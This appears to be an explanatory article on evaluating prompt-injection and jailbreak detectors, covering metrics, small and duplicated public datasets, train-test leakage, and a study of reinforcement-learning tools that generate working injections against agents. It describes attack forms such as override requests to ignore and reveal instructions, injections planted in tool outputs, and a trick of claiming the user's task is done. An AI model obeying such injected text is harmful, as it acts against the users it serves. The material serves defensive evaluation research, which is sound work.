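# Why near-perfect scores on small public attack datasets mislead about deployed defenses

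## Attack detectors, public attack datasets and the scores reported on them

Large language models, programs that reply to text with text, tend to follow instructions wherever they appear in their input. People exploit this to make a model do things that its developer, or the business running it, does not want. One common defense is a detector, a classifier that scores each input and flags it as an attack if the score is high enough. Developers mostly test detectors on public collections of known attacks and harmless prompts, and they often report 99% accuracy or better. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that such scores poorly predict how well the detectors work once companies deploy them on real user messages, emails and web pages.

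A jailbreak is an input with which a user tries to make a model produce output its developer forbids. For example, if a developer forbids a model to swear, a user might ask for the diary of a foul-mouthed pirate, hoping that the model will swear in character. A prompt injection is text intended to replace the instructions a model already has. It is direct when the user types it, as when a customer tells an airline's chatbot to forget about flights and write a poem. It is indirect when the model reads it in a document, web page or tool output. One sample input for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, an early detector, is a request to recommend one product over all others. If a seller put that request in a product review and a shopping assistant read it, it would be an indirect injection, and the shopper might never see it.

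People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The other sample input for the same detector asks the model to ignore its instructions and reveal them. Meta labels it a jailbreak, although it is a direct injection by the definitions above. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, criticizes people for mixing up the two threats in datasets as well as in speech. This affects scores because a detector trained to catch injections can do very poorly on a dataset whose "attacks" are not injections.

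### Where a detector sits and how it works

In a chatbot, a detector usually screens the user's message before the model processes it. An agent, meaning a model that calls tools such as email search or a banking interface and acts on the results, has more places to guard. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes the common arrangement, in which the detector scores what a tool returns before the text enters the model's input. If the detector flags the text, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. Developers like this design because it requires no change to the agent or the model.

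A missed injection reaches the agent, which may act on it, while a false alarm can make a legitimate task fail. In an example from Liu, a user asked an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned a two-word confirmation, and the detector PIGuard gave it the maximum score of 1.00. A system that drops flagged outputs would have failed the task even though there was no attack.

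Detectors can also screen a model's answers, or its internal state while it runs. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, separates all of these detectors from mitigation, which covers defenses that change something, for example by rewriting the prompt or retraining the model.

Most detectors that anyone can download are fine-tuned text classifiers. Developers train a small pretrained language model, often a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, on labeled attacks and benign prompts so that it gives each input a score between 0 and 1. *Sentinel* (Ivry and Nahum, 2025) uses a newer base model, ModernBERT-large. These classifiers are fast and much smaller than the models they protect. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the smaller of two Prompt Guard 2 detectors, takes about 19 milliseconds on a data-center chip to screen 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Longer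 inputs have to be split into segments.

A second approach uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. Liu gave two such models the user's request and one tool output, asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. A judge needs no training, but its results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested four wordings on the same Llama model. With one wording, the model caught 11% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of benign prompts, while with another it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

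A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Fomin recorded the 4,096 activations in the last layer of a Llama model at the end of the user's message, then trained a logistic regression on them. The regression multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of attack. This takes little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals.

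### Reading the scores

All three kinds of detector produce a score and compare it with a cut-off, so the same measures apply to each. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections hidden in PDF files, gives a full count of its main detector's right and wrong decisions on 2,919 test documents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with an injection | 971 | 2 | 973 |
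| Benign documents | 78 | 1,868 | 1,946 |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags (971 of 973, or 99.8%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags (78 of 1,946, or 4.0%). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks (971 of 1,049, or 92.6%). Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right (2,839 of 2,919, or 97.3%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.960), which is low if either is low.

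Precision, accuracy and F1 depend on the mix of attacks and benign inputs in the test. One third of these PDFs contain an injection, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 66.7% accurate. The scores also depend on which cases are counted. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, uses the standard definitions but generally leaves out responses in which a model failed, refused or gave a malformed answer, so its percentages can be calculated from fewer pages than the models received.

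Every figure in the table belongs to one threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and fewer detections, and a lower one means more of both. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, state the usual way to choose it. Decide on a tolerable false-positive rate α, score a set of benign prompts C with the detector's scoring function s, and set the threshold τ at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores:

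τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

With 1,000 benign prompts and α = 1%, τ is roughly the score that only ten of them exceed.

The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than guessing. The PDF detector's AUC was 0.998. Its test set has about 1.9 million possible pairs of one infected and one benign document. Ignoring ties, the infected document scored higher in all but about 3,800 of them.

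A near-perfect AUC can mislead because it averages over every threshold, including many that no company would tolerate. Meta reported that its first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 on English jailbreaks but caught only 21.2% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model's AUC is only about 0.01 higher, at 0.998, but it catches 97.5% at the same false-positive rate, more than four times as many.

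### The public datasets

The datasets behind these scores differ in size by a factor of several thousand, and their rows don't all contain the same kind of thing. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) are lists of things a model should refuse to do. The rows are mostly plain requests, and researchers who study jailbreaks add the tricks themselves. Running a detector on these rows alone measures how well it recognizes harmful topics rather than attempts to get around a rule.

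Indirect injection datasets reach their size by reusing each attacker instruction in many test cases. *InjecAgent* (2024) pairs 62 attacker instructions with 17 ordinary user requests to make 1,054 test cases. BIPIA, from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), has 86,250 test prompts but only 125 different attack instructions. It plants 75 of them at the start, middle or end of 350 texts (emails, news articles and tables), which gives 78,750 prompts. The other 7,500 combine 50 coding questions with the remaining 50 instructions. The experiments in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) used only 75 BIPIA instructions for training and testing combined.

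*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject to measure over-defense, the flagging of benign inputs because they resemble attacks in wording or form. NotInject contains no attacks, only harmless sentences with words such as "ignore" in them. By contrast, Hong and colleagues built JailbreakDB by merging 48 sources of jailbreaks with 14 sources of benign prompts.

| Dataset | Size | Share of attacks | Origin |
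|---|---|---|---|
| deepset/prompt-injections | 662 prompts (546 training, 116 test) | 40% | A software company's own collection, enlarged with translations and combined prompts |
| AdvBench | 500 harmful behaviors (520 in a widely used copy) and 500 harmful strings | 100% | A language model's output, from the researchers' examples |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviors (400 text, 110 with images) | 100% | Handwritten, from a summary of four AI companies' usage policies |
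| BIPIA | 626,250 training and 86,250 test prompts | 100%; 95% and 99% in two later versions with benign texts | 250 instructions planted in existing emails, articles, tables and coding questions |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 test cases | 100% | GPT-4 drafts with manual corrections |
| NotInject | 339 prompts | 0% | Benign prompts with trigger words |
| JailbreakDB | 445,752 jailbreaks and 1,094,122 benign prompts | 29% | A merger of 62 listed sources |

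The share of attacks in a dataset is worth checking before any accuracy figure. On a set that is all attacks, accuracy equals the detection rate and doesn't measure false alarms. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, generated a version of BIPIA with 175,000 attacks and 1,200 benign texts. A detector that flagged every input would be 99.3% accurate on it.

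Published figures for the deepset dataset disagree slightly. HiddenLayer says 37% of its prompts are attacks, which is the share in the training part, while deepset's own count of 263 injections among 662 prompts gives 40%. Subtracting the training part from deepset's totals leaves 60 attacks and 56 benign prompts in the test part. HiddenLayer also advises caution with this dataset, saying that most of its injections are meant to provoke politically biased text. Even smaller datasets remain in circulation. Lakera's *Evaluation Datasets*, a list of public data for customers who want to test the company's guardrails, includes one with 79 prompts and another with 104.

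### Near-perfect scores as their makers reported them

The deepset dataset came with one of the first downloadable detectors. deepset's *How to Prevent Prompt Injections* reports that the detector was 99.1% accurate on the holdout set, the data kept out of training, with a single failure. That score matches one error in 116 prompts. The developers took some care with the split, for example by keeping each prompt and its translation on the same side. deepset told users to treat the detector as an additional layer of security and to retrain it if their own legitimate prompts looked very different.

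The security company Protect AI distributes a detector whose first version, from 2023, reached an accuracy of 0.9999 on its evaluation set, according to the *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* (a model card is the description that developers publish alongside a model). Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, from 2024, lists 99.93% accuracy and 99.94% recall for the second version. The company also tested both versions on about 20,000 prompts that it had combined from three other datasets and excluded from training. On these prompts, accuracy was 94.8% for the first version and 95.25% for the second. The first version's error rate was therefore about one in twenty, compared with one in ten thousand on its original evaluation set. The card doesn't give a false-positive rate for this harder test, but the accuracy, precision and recall together imply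 a rate of about 9%.

Meta's figures for Prompt Guard 2 are better supported than most, because Meta tested on a private benchmark whose datasets were distinct from the training data and reported detection at a stated false-positive rate. Meta also ran the detector in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents, and reported that the larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks at a 3% loss of usefulness. That is a good result, but well below the 97.5% detection rate on the private benchmark. Meta also lists as a limitation that attackers may design inputs to get past this particular detector.

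Papers continued to report near-perfect scores in 2026. Fomin describes an AUC above 0.99 as the norm in papers that draw training and test data from the same datasets, and reproduced this with an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation (training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation) and 0.997 on separate test sets. The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses the upward or downward trend of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at a single intermediate layer of a model. It separated benign prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench requests with an AUC of 1.000 on one model, but its average over six pairs of datasets was 0.941. Hashmi and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.995 and an AUC of 1.000 on data from a public attack contest that included only 203 benign emails. The same detector's F1 on BIPIA was 0.730. On the PDFs in *CrackedPDFs*, a simple classifier that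 weighs words by frequency made no errors, but the researchers did not accept this as clean evidence because their audit had found shortcuts in the data.

Individual developers publish the highest scores. The card for *Prompt Injection Guard* lists accuracy and recall of 1.00, after rounding, on 1,754 examples that its developer had set aside from four public datasets. The score for *Prompt Injection Guardrail* is 100%, but on only 53 prompts, so the margin of error is wide.

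These results may all be correct, but a detector can score much lower on a different sample. The developer of *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* ran Protect AI's second version, the one with 99.94% recall, on deepset's 116 test prompts and measured a recall of 36.7%, or 22 of 60 attacks. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* lists an F1 of 0.235 for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on deepset's data and a recall of 97.3% on Gandalf, a set of attempts to extract a password. Differences in labeling probably explain part of this. Meta trained its detector to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and many of deepset's political prompts may contain none.

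Liu ran deepset's own detector, which had made only one error on its holdout set, on ordinary passages from software README files. It flagged every one, and Liu dropped it from the comparison. Labels cannot explain this result. deepset had warned that the detector suited only the kind of legitimate prompts it was trained on, and the 56 benign test prompts were of that kind, so they could not have exposed the problem. A score like 99.1% describes one detector at one threshold on one sample of text already collected, while a claim about a deployed system has to cover future inputs, including some from people who keep rewriting their attack until it gets through.

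## How much a small set of similar attacks can show

deepset's 99.1% accuracy with a single failure is possible only if the holdout set had between 106 and 117 prompts. deepset didn't state the size, but it very probably used the 116 prompts in the test part of its published dataset.

A result of one error in 116 prompts depends heavily on chance. If the detector's true error rate were exactly one in 116, a fresh set of the same size would contain no errors about 37% of the time and three or more about 8% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.02% to 4.7%, so the detector's accuracy could be anywhere from about 95.3% to 99.98%. At the upper error rate, it would make at most one error in 116 prompts only 2.5% of the time, and at the lower rate, it would make at least one error only 2.5% of the time.

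The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a range of 97.5% to 100.8% here, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a reasonably large sample. *Position* (2025) advises against using the theorem in language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred datapoints.

Accuracy also counts missed attacks and false alarms together, and deepset described the failure only as an edge case. If it was a missed attack, the detector caught 59 of the 60 attacks in the test part, and the exact interval for its miss rate extends to 8.9%. If it was a false alarm, the detector caught all 60, but its true miss rate could still be fairly high.

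### No misses in n attacks

Suppose a detector misses a share p of all attacks, and a tester tries n independent ones. The detector catches every one of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A detector with a miss rate above 3/n would get a perfect result less than 5% of the time. This is the rule of three, which people who monitor drug safety use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

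A detector that catches all 60 attacks in a test could still have a miss rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, it would catch all 60 in about one test out of 22. The *Prompt Injection Guardrail* detector scored 100% on 53 prompts, but its error rate could still be as high as about 5.5%. To rule out a miss rate of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 attacks with no misses. Rates that low matter because an attacker can try again after a failure.

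The rule covers only what the test could have detected. When a study reports no side effects from a drug, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a detector, that means asking how varied and difficult the attacks were.

### Attacks that share a template

The rule of three requires attacks to be independent, meaning that the result for one attack doesn't help predict the result for the next. Public datasets rarely meet this condition, because people and programs usually produce attacks by varying existing ones.

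The easiest way to make an attack dataset larger is to put many requests into one wrapper. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merges 20 public prompt-injection datasets. One of them, Agent Security Bench, contributes 2,000 attack templates, made by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. A detector that had learned the wording of the five wrappers could catch all 2,000. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, takes 9,225 attacks from three public sources and generates the rest from templates, mostly in the two attack types for which labeled examples are scarce. A detector could score well on those two types by learning a handful of patterns.

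Another way is to combine one request with many suffixes. The paper that introduced AdvBench also introduced a program that appends a string of random-looking characters to a request and keeps changing the string until the model complies. Each run can end with a different string, so a thousand runs on one request can produce a thousand rows. A detector might flag them all as gibberish and still miss the same request in fluent English. In *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks that combine text and images, two of the attack methods hide the request in the image and use one shared text instruction. The text prompts from each method are nearly identical, so a detector that reads only text would be tested on almost the same input every time.

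Even a careful developer can end up with correlated rows. For example, deepset kept each prompt and its translation in the same split, so its test set can count nearly the same attack twice.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this because people from the same village or household tend to give similar answers. Suppose n attacks come in groups of m, with one group per template. Let ρ be the correlation between the results (caught or missed) for two attacks from the same group. A shared template makes no difference when ρ = 0, and the detector catches either all of a group or none of it when ρ = 1.

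Each result has some variance σ², and each attack also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its group. Adding these up over all n attacks and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured detection rate:

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / n

With independent attacks it would be σ²/n. The n attacks therefore carry as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and n_eff is the effective sample size. Take 500 attacks from 10 templates of 50 each, with ρ = 0.8. The denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.8 = 40.2, so the effective sample size is about 12. A margin of error calculated from 500 would be too narrow by a factor of √40.2, or more than six.

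| ρ | Effective sample size of the 500 attacks | Highest miss rate still possible if the detector caught all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 21% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The last column gives the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the effective sample size, because 3/n is too rough for samples this small. These values are approximate, but even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by five sixths.

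A test with no misses can't be used to estimate ρ, because all the results are the same. The tester has to either take a value from tests of other detectors or assume ρ = 1 by counting templates instead of rows.

Published results for Meta's Prompt Guard give some idea of realistic values. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed it in front of an agent running on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and tried five kinds of ready-made attack on the same 420 tasks. Two kinds never succeeded and a third succeeded once, but the fourth succeeded in 20% of the tasks and the fifth in 31%. A tester who had used only the first two would have measured perfect protection over 840 attacks.

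Those five rates imply a ρ of about 0.22 for whether an attack succeeds. With 420 attacks of each kind, the 2,100 attacks therefore give only about as much information as 23 independent ones. The figure of 23 is rough because five kinds are too few to estimate ρ precisely.

### Finding near-duplicates

To count templates rather than rows, a tester first has to group the attacks that share a template. The simplest method computes a hash of each text, a short code that is the same for identical texts. This quickly finds exact copies among millions of rows, but changing a single character produces a completely different hash. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, therefore removes some trivial differences by normalizing texts before hashing them.

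Exact matching misses most of the repetition in ordinary text. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a comparison on 13,197 real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Exact matching identified 5.81% as duplicates, while a method based on overlapping word sequences identified 31.32%.

Overlap methods cut each text into short sequences of characters or words and compare the resulting sets. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. For example, "template" contains six different three-character sequences, and "templates" contains the same six and one more, so their similarity is 6/7, or about 0.86. The two would barely count as near-duplicates at *CuratorKIT*'s default threshold of 0.85.

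Comparing every pair of texts takes too long for a large dataset. The corpus that Damianakis and Psounis built contains 444,498 attacks, or almost 99 billion pairs. MinHash, a common shortcut, applies many random hash functions to each text's set of sequences and keeps a list of the lowest value from each function. The probability that two texts have the same lowest value for a given function equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching values estimates that similarity. The program then sorts texts into buckets by parts of these lists and compares only texts that share a bucket.

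*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, includes a check of this kind on its own 200 test questions, comparing sequences of eight characters. No two questions were identical, so hashing would have found no duplicates. But 38 were redundant at a similarity of 0.8, leaving 162 distinct questions. An interval calculated from 200 questions is therefore too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. The correction is small because all the repetition came from one of four sources and the largest group had only 12 questions.

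*SkillCenter* (2026), a library of written instructions for AI agents, reports that 11.5% of its entries have near-duplicates, but calls this a lower bound because overlap methods miss paraphrases. Overlap methods can also remove prompts that share a template but ask for different pictures, so *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, avoids them.

Someone testing a detector needs to find the template that the attacks share. Measuring text overlap between attacks will usually reveal a long template around short requests, but it can easily miss a one-line template around long requests, because most of the text differs.

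A third method compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program groups texts whose embeddings are close enough, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. *PHANTOM* counts one prompt in each group C as the representative and the others as redundant, which gives a simple measure for N prompts:

redundancy = Σ(|C| − 1) / N

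By this formula, 19% of the questions in *FUSE* are redundant.

Embeddings can catch paraphrases, but any threshold will produce errors. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares benchmark problems with similar texts in training data. Between 60% and 85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates. The *Fine-T2I* developers treated every pair above 0.8 as duplicates, but the texts and embedding models were different, so those percentages can't be applied directly to their dataset.

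A bigger problem for attack data is that embeddings mostly capture the topic. Two attacks that use the same trick can end up far apart if one aims to get money transferred and the other to get a file deleted, while two different tricks aimed at the money transfer can end up close together. To measure this, Damianakis and Psounis replaced the attackers' requests with a placeholder, clustered the resulting templates by embedding, and compared the clusters with their own technique labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without the repetitive templates from Agent Security Bench, an ordinary embedding scored 0.33. Instructing the embedding model to represent the rhetorical strategy instead of the topic raised the score only to 0.37.

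### Measured duplication in attack datasets

Many of the 520 requests in AdvBench are near-copies of one another. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests had at least one near-identical counterpart, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. At 0.85, about 11% of the requests had no counterpart.

There is no agreed similarity threshold for calling two prompts duplicates, and short requests for harmful things may all look somewhat alike. Golchin and Wetter therefore ran the same check on an equal number of school math problems from GSM8K, and nearly 94% of those had no duplicate at a threshold of 0.85. At that threshold, 16% of HarmBench was duplicated, a much smaller share than for AdvBench but larger than the 3.5% for a math sample of the same size.

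If 89% of AdvBench's requests belong to groups of two or more, the dataset has at most about 290 distinct requests at that threshold, and possibly far fewer. Golchin and Wetter argue that one response per group is enough to judge how a model handles the group's shared intent, so counting the whole group can inflate a safety score. Researchers who then place all 520 requests in the same jailbreak wrapper also repeat the attack method.

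The prompt-injection datasets contain a much larger share of exact copies than web-scraped text does. Damianakis and Psounis started with 868,374 records and removed 48.8% of them because another record had the same attack instruction. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that between 3% and 14% of web-scraped text was near-duplicates, a looser category than exact copies.

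About 95% of the removed copies came from two sources. TaskTracker, a dataset of instructions planted in other text, shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions. Submissions to the 2024 SaTML capture-the-flag contest shrank from 131,637 to 47,682.

These figures understate the repetition because the comparison was byte by byte, so an extra space made an attack count as new. Another competition, LLMail-Inject, still had 148,514 distinct submissions after exact duplicates were removed. Damianakis and Psounis left it out of their main counts of techniques because its near-duplicates would have dominated the totals. They also separated the wrappers from the requests where possible, which gave 63,529 distinct templates, only 4,663 of them from sources other than LLMail-Inject. The five wrappers from Agent Security Bench account for 2,000 of those 4,663.

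Some test sets should contain copies. If 500 people send the same message to a chatbot, a test meant to represent its traffic should count that message 500 times. But the 400 versions of each wrapper in Agent Security Bench reflect the number of tool names in the benchmark, not how often attackers use the wrapper. Copies cause a further problem when they fall on both sides of a training and test split, because the detector is then tested on copies of examples it was trained on.

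### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defense

In November 2026, He and colleagues published an experiment on whether a larger collection of working attacks is better training data. It studies agents that learn to ignore injections, rather than separate detectors, but it addresses the same question of how much one can infer from the number of attacks.

He and colleagues used two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*) and PISmith (*PISmith*, 2026). Both train a language model to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The attacker model writes a group of injections for a given goal, the tool tries each one on the target agent, and training makes the successful ones more likely. He and colleagues kept every injection that worked.

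PISmith found more working injections than RL-Hammer, but training on them left the agent easier to attack. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Next, He and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked the two resulting agents with three methods that were not used in the training: a fixed list of attacks and two search programs that kept rewriting an injection for up to about 250 attempts per task. The best method against the agent trained on PISmith's collection succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the best method against the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

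He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the agent imitates its own correct behavior instead of learning from rewards. They also tested PIPETTE, their own attack tool. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the best attack succeeded.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
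|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Attacks collected on Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four settings, but the percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, pointed out that 19 tasks against 11 is a small test. The other three differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two tasks each. Even the eight-task gap would arise by chance about one time in nine if the two collections were equally good and the two agents had faced separate samples of tasks. The agents actually faced the same 40 tasks, so comparing their results task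 by task might give a clearer answer.

The tasks were not independent either. They combine various user requests with just 17 attacker goals, and all ten tasks set in the messaging app Slack have the same goal. He and colleagues' full set has 420 tasks, and running both search programs on all of them could have taken 209,160 runs for each defense. They deliberately picked tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the attacks' success rates would probably be lower on average tasks.

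PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best defense in every setting, so size itself did no harm. He and colleagues think the important difference was variety. In their view, RL-Hammer and PISmith find a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, and then apply it to task after task. Both tools reward variety only in the wording. RL-Hammer measures it by word overlap or embedding distance, much like the searches for near-duplicates described above. Wen and colleagues reported that their attacker model earned these rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while it kept using the same trick. PISmith encourages less predictable wording, but does so less once enough attacks succeed.

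To check this explanation, He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique. A language model read each working injection and described how it redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The researchers turned the descriptions into embeddings and used sparse dictionary learning to find 32 building blocks, a few of which can be combined to approximate each description. Another language model graded how fully these building blocks explained an attack from outside the collection, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

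They repeated this after every 25 steps of attacker training, always using the same list of unseen attacks. If a tool kept finding techniques that other attackers also use, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the first two rounds.

PIPETTE uses the same grading during the search itself, to decide on an extra reward for each injection:

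extra reward = success × (1 − score)

Success is 1 or 0, and the score measures how well the techniques found so far explain the injection. A working injection that uses a new technique earns nearly the full reward, while a reworded old injection earns almost nothing. PIPETTE updates its list of techniques every 25 steps and keeps the old entries, so the attacker model gains nothing by returning to an earlier technique. Its final scores on the unseen attacks were about 0.60 and 0.77.

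This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because PIPETTE's collections also differed in size and in how the tool sampled attacks. He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety was the only cause. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgments.

The full PIPETTE system changes the agent's training as well. The agent learns to check whether a tool's output contains instructions and whether its next action serves the user's request. The average success rate across five kinds of ready-made attack fell from 33.3% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 0.43% on Llama-3.1-8B. When there was no attack, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of tasks, slightly more than the original's 62%.

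Across the three models that He and colleagues tested this way, the two search programs succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. One of those models, GPT-OSS-20B, had been vulnerable on 92.5% of them before the training. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the programs failed on all 40. If the tasks were independent, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Because the tasks cover only 17 attacker goals, the upper limit is probably higher.

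## Leakage between training and test data, and detectors that learn the dataset

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a detector, or the choice of its threshold, before the test. It makes a score a poor guide to deployment, because a deployed detector must judge messages that had not been written when it was trained. Security researchers have warned about leakage for years. Liu cites two catalogs of common mistakes that include it: *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), by Arp and colleagues, and *Chasing Shadows* (2026), by Evertz and colleagues, which covers research on language models.

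### Copies, near-copies and shared templates

Exact copies are the easiest kind of leakage to find. When Fomin combined 18 public datasets, 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies of prompts in another dataset. All of them were benign, mostly stock instructions and email headers. A random split puts many such copies in both the training and test data, so a detector can get credit for correctly classifying benign prompts it saw in training.

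Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark for detecting jailbreaks as they change over time, drew on two collections, and some jailbreaks in one were versions of prompts in the other. Training data from an early period could therefore contain a jailbreak that was supposed to appear later. *JailbreaksOverTime* compared the first 150 characters of each text and removed 18 jailbreaks whose dates didn't fit.

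Comparing opening characters misses paraphrases. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, therefore checks each test source for both shared word sequences and similar meaning. AdvBench shared few long word sequences with the training data, but about 15% of its requests had a close paraphrase there, above the study's 5% limit for either kind of overlap.

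Two prompts can also share a template without being copies. *TAP* (2026), which trains language models to refuse unsafe requests among other things, compared 144 test prompts from HarmBench with 2,851 training examples. No test prompt had the same first 60 characters as a training example, but two were close matches when compared by embedding. In one match, the test prompt and the training example asked for passages from different Harry Potter books. A model that had learned to refuse this pattern would get the test prompt right whichever book it named. Two prompts out of 144 can't have changed the overall result much, although *TAP* acknowledges that the model may have benefited from looser patterns across HarmBench.

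One remedy for leakage is to remove whole templates. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) first dropped 194 prompts that overlapped with its models' training data. If any of those prompts came from a handwritten jailbreak template, the paper also dropped every other prompt made from that template. This second step removed only 46 more prompts but eliminated 18 of the 114 templates.

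Attacks can share the request instead of the wrapper. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published attack family all made the same request and differed mainly in the suffix. They built a replacement with 850 different requests, but these all share one attack template, so a random split would leak the template, though not the request.

### Public test data and released detectors

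Someone who downloads a detector can't control what its developers trained it on. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a software library that runs many detectors through one interface, therefore marks some benchmark scores in its documentation with a warning sign. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the page that explains the scores, gives an example in which the sign means that deepset trained on that benchmark's dataset. The table below combines figures from the library's pages *Deepset*, *Jasper*, *PIGuard* and *Prompt Guard 2*.

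| Detector | F1 on deepset's dataset | False-positive rate on NotInject |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.992 (flagged) | 70.5% |
| Jasper | 0.983 (flagged) | 84.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.800 | 8.4% (flagged) |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.235 | 3.2% |

The flag doesn't necessarily mean that a detector's training data included the test prompts. Before rounding, deepset's F1 is 0.991597, or 118/119. A detector gets this score if it catches 59 of the 60 attacks in the test split of deepset's dataset and raises no false alarms. Mozilla.ai therefore probably used the 116 test prompts that deepset had kept out of training, and deepset's only error was probably a missed attack. Jasper's score matches catching 58 of the 60 attacks, again with no false alarms.

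Training and testing on data from the same source was enough to produce these scores. Both detectors separated deepset's attacks from its benign prompts almost perfectly, yet they flagged most of the harmless sentences in NotInject. Liu also tested a detector from Jasper's developer on 7,504 ordinary passages from README files, business emails and educational web pages, and it flagged 99.9% of them.

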